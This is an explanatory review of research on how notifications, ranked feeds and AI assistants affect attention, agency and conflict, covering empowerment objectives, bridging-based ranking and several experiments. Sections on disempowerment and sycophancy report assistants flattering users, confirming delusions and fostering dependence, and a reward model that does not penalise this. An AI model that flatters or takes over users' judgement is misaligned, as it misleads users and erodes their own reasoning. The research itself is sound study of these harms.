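*Coordinates* describes a related system that let users assign a dollar cost to being interrupted in different kinds of meeting and at different times of day. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) cites evidence that these costs vary from person to person, so a single price would be wrong for many people. Researchers can instead observe what people will pay to avoid interruptions, but the results can be hard to interpret. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment gave up money to keep a tool that limited their phone use, but they may have been paying to sleep better or waste less time as much as to avoid interruptions.

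An app that sends alerts to increase engagement can use a similar calculation with different inputs, comparing the chance that the user opens the alert with the chance that they turn notifications off. The unfinished job application would not affect the decision.

### Assistants that speak first

An assistant that starts conversations has to make the same decision as Horvitz's alerting system, often with less structured evidence than an inbox and a calendar. *ProactEgoMem*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests whether models that watch first-person video can pick out what matters as it happens, without being asked. In one clip, MMDuet made 39 calls when only two relevant events had occurred. In another, Gemma4-31B started 111 one-second records for seven events.

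The researchers chose these clips to illustrate failures, so their error rates are not typical. Models also missed events, especially in laboratory footage, where objects are harder to recognise. The average share of events that prompted a notification there was half that in everyday scenes, and both open and proprietary models did worse. A needless notification interrupts the user with no offsetting benefit, while a missed event causes delay. Lowering the threshold for notifying the user reduces missed events but increases needless notifications.

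The benchmark scores whether an event occurred, so even a perfect score would not show that an assistant had good timing. The assistant might correctly detect that a user had left their keys in the kitchen, but tell them during a difficult phone call. To estimate the harm of that interruption, researchers would need to record what the user was doing and how well they resumed it afterwards, as the studies of notifications try to do.

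### The cost is outside the app

Suppose the person writing the job application taps a notification at 9:20, watches a video for three minutes and leaves. The app records an opened alert and a completed view, but not the half-written sentence in another program or the ten minutes the person then spends reading old messages.

Many of the changes in Castelo and colleagues' trial would have been invisible to an app in the same way. A social media company that looked only at its own records would have seen only that a user was inactive for two weeks. During the block, people reported spending more time on offline activities such as exercise and seeing others in person, with a standardised effect of 0.70. They also reported feeling more connected to other people (0.29) and sleeping slightly more (0.14).

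Notifications also come from many senders. If fifteen apps each send four alerts a day, none of them sends many, but the user gets sixty. The harm from one more alert depends on what the other fourteen apps have just sent, and no single app has that information.

The maker of a phone's operating system is better placed, because it can log switches between apps and hold back alerts from all of them. An assistant with access to the user's screen and calendar could do something similar. Either would still miss a conversation at the dinner table unless it listened for speech, as Horvitz's prototypes did in the office. To measure more of the harm from interruptions, a system has to monitor more of the user's life, and people may reasonably refuse to give a company that access just to be interrupted at better times.

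## How can a loss of agency be detected?

A phone that holds back alerts until its owner stops typing protects their attention by deciding for them when alerts appear. Some owners would welcome this, but others would feel managed. Researchers trying to measure agency have looked at four things.

Take an accountant who has spent six months using an AI assistant for her spreadsheets and her letters to clients. An observer could ask four questions about her, with these invented answers:

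- Does she feel in control? Yes, more than before, because she no longer dreads the spreadsheets.
- Does she do what she intended to do? Yes. She plans to finish by five and usually does.
- Does she act for reasons she endorses? Less than she used to. The assistant drafts stern letters to clients who pay late, and she sends them, although on reflection she thinks a client in trouble deserves a phone call.
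- Could she manage without the assistant? No longer. When it went down for a day, she made mistakes that she wouldn't have made in her first year.

A survey of how capable she feels and a log of her hours would both show an improvement. Such a case is realistic. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on long-term use, lists a stronger sense of autonomy among the immediate benefits of assistants and weaker skills and self-trust among the later risks. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise.

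### Asking people and checking the logs

Psychologists have long measured how autonomous people feel. According to self-determination theory, a body of research on motivation, people thrive when they have autonomy, competence and good relationships. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) proposed testing recommenders with one of the theory's questionnaires, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. It covers whether people's actions fit their own values, whether they take an interest in why they act as they do, and how easily others control them.

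The index measures a trait of an individual, but its average across many users can be used to test a product. Varshney points to its earlier use in assessing technologies for older adults, but did not try it on a recommender. A company that tried this would have to assign feeds at random, because the users of one feed may have been more autonomous to begin with. It might also have to wait months for a stable trait to change. Users' feelings can also mislead, as in the experiments where controls that did nothing still made users more satisfied.

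Researchers can check whether people act as they intended by asking about their plans and comparing the answers with logs. The results depend heavily on whether the question asks what people expect to do or what they want to do. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, people predicted their use of the studied apps fairly accurately, but on average they wanted to use their phones considerably less. Someone who correctly predicts that they will scroll for two hours may have wanted to stop after one.

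A gap between plan and behaviour isn't always a loss of agency. A person who planned to spend ten minutes online may stay for an hour because a friend has written with bad news. Only the person can say whether they endorse the change, and their answer may depend on when someone asks.

### How much of a feed follows the user's interests?

For feeds, Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, propose a measure that needs no questionnaire. They define attentional agency as the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. Their model has a user, a platform that puts items in order, and an "advocate" who wants to influence what the user sees, such as an advertiser or an influencer. The platform chooses the order that maximizes:

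λU + (1 − λ)V

U is the value that the platform expects the order to have for the user, V is its expected value for the advocate, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Two ratios then describe the result:

Pull = U at the platform's chosen λ ÷ U when λ = 1

Push = V at the platform's chosen λ ÷ V when λ = 0

Suppose a screen has room for three items. A user values a friend's news at 10, a recipe at 6 and an advertisement at 2, while the advertiser values the advertisement at 10 and the other two at 0. The user gives full attention to the first item on the screen, half as much to the second and none to the third.

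| Order | Value to user | Value to advertiser | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, recipe, advertisement | 13 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Friend, advertisement, recipe | 11 | 5 | 85% | 50% |
| Advertisement, friend, recipe | 7 | 10 | 54% | 100% |

A platform with λ = 0.65 picks the middle row. Pull and Push don't always conflict this sharply. If the user were shopping for exactly what the advertiser sells, both could reach 100 percent.

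The measure is practical because platforms already estimate the quantities it needs. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that platforms publish Pull and Push for different groups of users, which would show whether some groups have less say than others over what they see.

But platforms estimate U from behaviour, and if a platform interprets every compulsive click as a desire, a feed full of bait can have a Pull of 100 percent. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this, and name attentional addiction as a case where what people attend to and what is good for them can diverge. Pull is also relative to the best the platform could do with its present knowledge, so a platform that knows almost nothing about a user can have a perfect Pull. The measure is good at detecting when an outsider's interests displace the user's apparent interests, but it can't detect a conflict between the user's impulses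 and aims.

### Judgements that users hand over

Logs don't record people's values, so it is hard to tell from them whether someone acted for reasons they endorse. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values.

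Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It could pressure them into ranking economic needs above conservation. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their position, and they send it because they are short of time.

Since people rarely spell out their values to an assistant, the team mostly rated disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that summarises patterns without showing researchers the conversations themselves. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A second rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and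 severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the frequency of severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

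Mild cases of each kind occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Users usually asked for the responses they got, such as a judgment on whether they were in the wrong or a message to send to a partner, and accepted them with little resistance.

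The team also looked for signs that harm had already happened. They found evidence of distorted actions, such as regret over a message the assistant had written, in about 1 in 5,600 conversations, and evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in about 1 in 2,100. The true rates are probably higher, because a person who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for a loss of agency received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings therefore seem to reveal a loss of agency only once the user has noticed it.

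This matters for assistants that learn from human approval. The researchers used a language model to write 3,600 conversations that might tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to do so. They then sampled 32 answers to each and picked the best using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model did not reliably penalise them.

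The frequencies are rough estimates. The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The team also rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't recognise someone who asks for a verdict every evening. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the study covered only one company's product. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude conversations, using the same software.

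The definition also leaves out much of what happened to the accountant. Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered if they forget how to navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. In their view, a lost skill matters only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

### Taking the assistant away

The direct way to find out whether people can manage without an assistant is to remove it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did this in three randomised experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems. Just over half could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so typing "answer?" was enough to get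 the solution. They then removed the assistant without warning for the last three.

Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. The researchers therefore treated skipping as a sign of low persistence. A second experiment repeated the first with 667 people, and a third used reading-comprehension questions with 201. These are the results for the final three problems, after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or lacked basic skills:

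| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying. The exclusions removed 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it, which left the comparison group stronger. The second experiment fixed this by testing people before anyone had help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Across the three experiments, the evidence that unaided performance fell is better than the evidence that people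 gave up more easily.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own, while people who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same as the comparison group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 percent, far more than the comparison group, although neither had any help. People who made different choices probably differed in skill or motivation from the start, even though the short initial test found no significant difference.

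Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Instant answers may change their sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort feels excessive. People who never struggle alone also don't find out what they can do. A more mundane explanation is that participants didn't want to do the work a machine had just been doing for them when the pay was the same. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with daily use.

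In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers two tasks that required learning an unfamiliar programming library, with a limit of 35 minutes. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The engineers who used AI scored 17 percent lower, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Some spent more than 30 percent of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

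Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six patterns of AI use. Average quiz scores were between 65 and 86 percent for three of the patterns, and between 24 and 39 percent for the other three. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the high scorers used the assistant to build understanding, for example by asking follow-up questions or by asking only about concepts while writing the code themselves. Only 26 people were spread over the six patterns, so each average is based on a handful of engineers, who again chose their own approach.

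Other experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked for explanations. A randomised experiment with high-school students, cited by Liu and colleagues, provides better evidence that an assistant's design matters. Practising mathematics with GPT-4 worsened the students' later unaided work, but a version built to guide them like a tutor did less harm.

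A loss of agency would not show up in a record of how well people perform with help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic puzzle experiment in which people consistently performed better with AI than they did afterwards on their own. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

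A drop in unaided skill isn't always a loss of agency. The accountant may be happy never to build another spreadsheet, just as most people are happy not to do long division. It becomes a loss if she wanted to keep the skill, or if she needs it to notice when the assistant is wrong. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested the ability to find errors and read code because engineers need both to supervise code that AI writes.

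### Empowerment as an objective

All of these instruments detect a loss after it has happened. Some researchers have instead tried to put a person's ability to act directly into an assistant's objective, using a quantity called empowerment. It measures how much a person's actions can influence their future state, and its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question:

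empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S given A)

S is the state the person will be in after a set number of steps, and A is the sequence of actions they take. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the future state, and H(S given A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among their actions. If the result of every action is certain, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different states the person can reach.

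In a hypothetical example, a woman stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid. At each step she can stay put or move up, down, left or right. Blocks fill the four squares next to her, and the corners are empty. An assistant can remove blocks but doesn't know where she wants to go.

| Blocks | Squares she can be in after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| All in place | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
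| Right-hand block removed | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| All removed | 9 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits |

The formula uses information because a count of possible outcomes doesn't show whether the woman's actions affect them. If a trapdoor dropped her on a random square whatever she did, she could end up in any of nine places, but her empowerment would be zero. If she can only stay put or try to step right, and the step works half the time, her empowerment over one step is about 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit if it always works.

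An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment removes all the blocks in her way and lets her walk. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built such assistants by adding a measure of human empowerment to reinforcement learning. They describe the assistant as clearing a path for people instead of carrying them to a goal. They tested the method with real users, which they believe nobody had done successfully before. It could not outperform an assistant that knew the person's goal, so its advantage is in cases where the goal is hard to infer.

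Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed the approach further but tested it only on simulated people. They note that reversing one sign in the objective would produce a system that minimizes a person's control. They also assume there is only one person to help, and warn that designers must be careful about whose empowerment they maximize. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) addresses how helping one person can reduce someone else's control. If the assistant frees the woman by pushing a block into a doorway, it may trap someone in the next room.

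### Are more options the same as more agency?

Suppose the woman wants to sit in a corner and read. From a corner of the empty room she can reach six squares in two steps, so her empowerment is 2.58 bits, compared with 3.17 bits in the middle. An assistant whose only objective is her empowerment would favor the middle, and might even block the corner to keep her there. Myers and colleagues consider this conflict perhaps the main risk of their method, because pursuing one goal often limits a person's ability to pursue others.

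In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants gave up money to keep a tool that set limits on their phone use that they couldn't lift until the next day. The tool reduced what they could do that evening but helped them act as they had intended. An assistant that maximized their options over the next hour would have removed the limits.

An assistant could avoid mistaking some restrictions for a loss of agency by measuring empowerment further into the future. Someone who can't open a video app at nine may finish a job application by ten, and have a choice of jobs a month later. But people also make commitments that permanently narrow their options, such as having a child or promising to look after a parent, and they don't regard these as a loss of agency. Looking further ahead also takes more computation. With five possible actions at each step, ten steps give almost ten million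 sequences.

The result also depends on which states count as different. If every video is a separate state, an endless feed offers a huge number of futures and its users are highly empowered. If the only states are "spent the evening scrolling" and "did something else", the same feed may leave a user with little influence over which one happens. Deciding which differences matter requires some idea of what people care about, and the method was supposed to work without one.

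And people can lose agency with all their options intact. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages could have written their own.

Empowerment is a poor definition of agency, but it could still be a useful part of an objective. When an assistant doesn't know what someone wants, removing an obstacle is safer than choosing a goal for them. The objective could penalize an assistant for reducing the user's options while it is guessing at their goal, unless the user asked for the restriction, as people do when they set themselves a time limit.

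An assistant that builds every spreadsheet for the accountant increases what she can achieve while it is running. The calculation would also have to include days when the assistant is unavailable. If the objective also counted what she could achieve on those days, the assistant would sometimes score higher by explaining a formula and letting her write the next one herself.

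## How can conflict caused by a system be measured and reduced?

The accountant's stern letters also affect her clients. If a client of ten years leaves because of a letter the accountant would not have written herself, the assistant has helped cause a conflict between two people who know each other. A feed can cause conflict on a larger scale by showing millions of people the rudest things their political opponents wrote that day, which can leave them with a lower opinion of people they have never met. Researchers have studied hostility between groups mainly in feeds, and quarrels between individuals mainly in assistants.

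### Ratings, classifiers and apologies

Political scientists use the term affective polarisation for dislike of people on the other political side. They measure it with a feeling thermometer, a scale on which people rate supporters of the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rejects every policy of a party can still rate its supporters at 70, so the scale separates dislike from disagreement. Some researchers report only the rating of opponents, while others report the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side, which also shrinks if people rate their own side lower.

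Anger can pass within hours, so researchers also ask people how angry they feel while they read. They can't ask this about every post, but a classifier, a program that labels text, can flag millions of hostile posts. It measures what a post expresses, which may differ from the post's effect on readers. For example, a furious complaint about a late train probably won't change anyone's view of the opposing political party.

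Researchers usually measure quarrels between individuals by asking a person how sure they are of being right and how willing they are to apologise or make amends in some other way. The answers describe intentions and come from only one side of the quarrel.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

A feed full of angry posts may reflect the accounts a person follows rather than how the platform ranks posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated these two effects in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked Twitter feed, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

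The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of opponents afterwards | | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of own side afterwards | | +0.08 |
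| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. But participants barely preferred the tweets the engagement ranking chose, and they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The results were similar when Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, judge the tweets' content.

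The researchers then simulated a feed made of the ten tweets each person had most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A feed that followed people's wishes could leave them hearing even less from the other side.

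The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and engagement ranking had already picked half of them. That pool may have included too few polite tweets from opponents to choose from. The audit also recorded reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether a worse opinion of opponents lasts until the next day.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

To find out whether hostile posts have a more lasting effect, researchers have to change what people see and survey them later. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's help, and reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

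The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the researchers altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen half of the participants. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Everyone else kept their normal feed.

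| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to them | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards opponents the day after the experiment ended | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Sadness while reading changed in the same direction as anger. When participants looked back on the week, neither their anger nor their sadness differed significantly from the control group's, so the changes were probably short-lived. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their use of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

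The estimated effects on warmth are small and imprecise. For people who saw fewer hostile posts, the true gain could plausibly be between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees. This uncertainty may explain why a small increase in hostile posts seemed to matter as much as removing nearly all of them. The experiment also covered only people who used X on a computer during an election campaign and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political.

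Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and expect any effect on engagement to be small. But people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 percent of what they viewed, compared with 0.74 percent in the control group. This difference could be due to chance, but if it were real, a drop of more than a third in reposts would matter to a company.

### Why larger experiments found no effect

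Researchers working with Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four: a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts, less material from like-minded sources and no political advertisements. None of the four had a detectable effect on polarisation. A 2026 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between ranked and chronological feeds and also found no change in affective polarisation.

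These results seem to conflict with the Twitter audit, in which ranked tweets were more hostile than chronological ones. The size of the change may be one reason. A chronological feed still contains every hostile post by the accounts a person follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine in ten. The Meta experiments also changed the source or order of posts without selecting for tone. A person who sees more posts from opponents may see more insults as well as more good arguments. Piccardi and colleagues cite some experiments in which exposure to the other side reduced polarisation and others in which exposure increased it.

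Ranking may also affect what people write. If hostile posts reach more readers, politicians and journalists have a reason to write more of them, and these posts appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds can't detect this, because everyone in it reads posts written for the existing ranking. So the null results are good evidence that switching an individual user to a chronological feed won't make them like their opponents more within a few months, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

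### Favouring what opponents both approve

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, in which users write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate the notes. The system shows a note publicly only if it does well under a model of this form, which Wojcik and colleagues described in 2022, when the programme was called Birdwatch:

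predicted rating = m + r + n + (v × w)

- m is the general intercept, a baseline for all ratings.
- r is the rater's intercept, which is higher for people who rate most notes generously.
- n is the note's intercept, which is higher for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint.
- v and w are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. When they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating.

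The system finds the values of all these quantities that best reproduce the actual ratings, so people who tend to agree about notes get similar viewpoint factors without having to declare their politics. It then uses only n to evaluate each note.

In an invented example, a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The general intercept is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous, so r is 0. Raters on the left have a viewpoint factor of −1 and those on the right have +1. Ten people rate each of two notes:

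| | Left: helpful | Right: helpful | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint factor (w) | Note's intercept (n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a rater on the left, and 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for one on the right. Viewpoint fully explains these ratings, so the note's intercept, which measures general helpfulness, is 0. Viewpoint can't explain note B's ratings, which average 0.8 on both sides, so its intercept is 0.3. Note B therefore ranks higher, although note A has more approval overall. The real system also penalises large intercepts more than large viewpoint factors, so it would attribute most of note A's approval to viewpoint even without the one dissenter.

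### Testing bridging on three platforms

Most posts in a feed have no such ratings, so a ranking system has to predict who would approve of them or judge them by their wording. Stray and colleagues compared both approaches in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, and assigned each person at random to a control group or one of five rankings. Three of the five came from a competition:

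- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
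- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, roughly the amount it grows in two and a half years on average in the United States. Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees, but that figure covers only warmth towards opponents. In the Challenge, the gap shrank partly because people rated their own party less warmly.

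General trust in other people rose slightly. Empathy for the other side, support for political violence, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary of the results, adds that surveys inside the feed detected no effects. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, surveys inside the feed had shown larger gains in warmth than the final survey did, so the two experiments agree less closely than their headline figures suggest.

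Two of the five rankings, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", each reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount (0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations, respectively). The reduction from "Diverse Approval", the ranking closest to the method behind Community Notes, was not statistically significant. All five estimates were reductions, but the experiment was too small to show that any ranking was better than another. It therefore supports changing what people see more than it supports bridging in particular.

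The new rankings had little effect on engagement. On average, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, and that these rankings may have displaced posts people valued. A company that measured only conflict would have missed these worse experiences.

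Stray and colleagues expect the benefits would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because their extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarised users also tend to share less polarising material, and writers might adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible, but it is a prediction. Some of the team are now building ranking software for Bluesky, a smaller social network, where users will be able to choose such feeds.

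### Does bridging bury justified anger?

Suppose tenants post documents that show a landlord is evicting families illegally. People who side with tenants approve of the post and people who side with landlords don't, so it gets the same pattern of ratings as note A. A baseless insult aimed at landlords could get that pattern too. The model uses only who approved of what, so it would give both posts a low score. The objection that bridging buries justified anger is therefore correct in principle, and how much it matters in practice depends on the design.

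A system based on approval doesn't penalise anger itself. The tenants' post can still score well if its documents persuade some of the landlords' usual allies, which gives the tenants a reason to include that evidence. A system that judges wording can lower a post for its tone, however good the evidence. One of the two rankings in the Challenge that significantly reduced polarisation penalised moral outrage, and the version without that penalty had no significant effect. The difference between those two versions could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the benefit depends on the penalty most likely to lower posts that express justified anger.

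Piccardi and colleagues used a stricter test, moving a post in the feed only if it expressed four hostile attitudes. An angry but factual complaint would probably not be moved. Even so, a third of the political posts participants saw before the intervention counted as hostile.

Stray and colleagues answer that they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. But warmer ratings on a feeling thermometer can result from either reconciliation or ignorance. People might feel warmer towards landlords because the two sides had reached a fair settlement, or because they had never heard about the evictions. To tell these apart, a company would need another measure, such as how many people see well-documented complaints before and after a change in ranking.

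Another weakness is that a single viewpoint factor can represent only one main division. If left and right both approve of a false claim about a small religious minority, the claim looks like common ground, and the few members of the minority who object barely affect its score.

Milli and colleagues simulated a milder alternative that ranked tweets by what each person wanted to see and used hostility only to break ties. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. A reader who wanted to see the tenants' post would not lose it to a more polite post that they wanted less.

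### When an assistant takes the user's side

If someone asks an assistant about the quarrel over the election jibe, the assistant has only that person's account. A sycophantic assistant, one that tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, will probably tell the person they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and how it affects people.

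The researchers first gave eleven language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's actions 51 percent of the time on average. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, which newer models have overtaken, so current rates may differ.

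The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that the forum had ruled on, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The table compares people who received endorsement with those who received criticism:

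| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label changed the effect on people's judgements, so a less chatty style or a notice that the adviser is a machine would probably not help. Participants rated the endorsing replies higher and were 13 percent more willing to return for similar advice. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to endorse users more.

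The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with criticism. Part of the gap may exist because criticism made people more willing to apologise, not because endorsement made them less willing. They left out a neutral reply because people often took neutrality as approval. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their own conflicts, in which case their reluctance to apologise is not a harm.

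In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested 1,099 people and found that one conversation with a sycophantic assistant made them no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with a neutral one. If neutral replies come across as approval, the comparison could hide a real harm, and a neutral assistant would have to raise the other person's side of the story to avoid contributing to it. If they don't, criticism may account for much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured.

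### Other people after a flattering assistant

An assistant can also weaken a relationship without causing a quarrel. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, then imagined taking the same problem to a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (a standardised effect of 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

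A longer trial assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. Compared with the neutral group, they spent as much time with other people and felt just as well understood by them. But the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the assistant by 0.56 points, and the sycophantic group by only 0.13.

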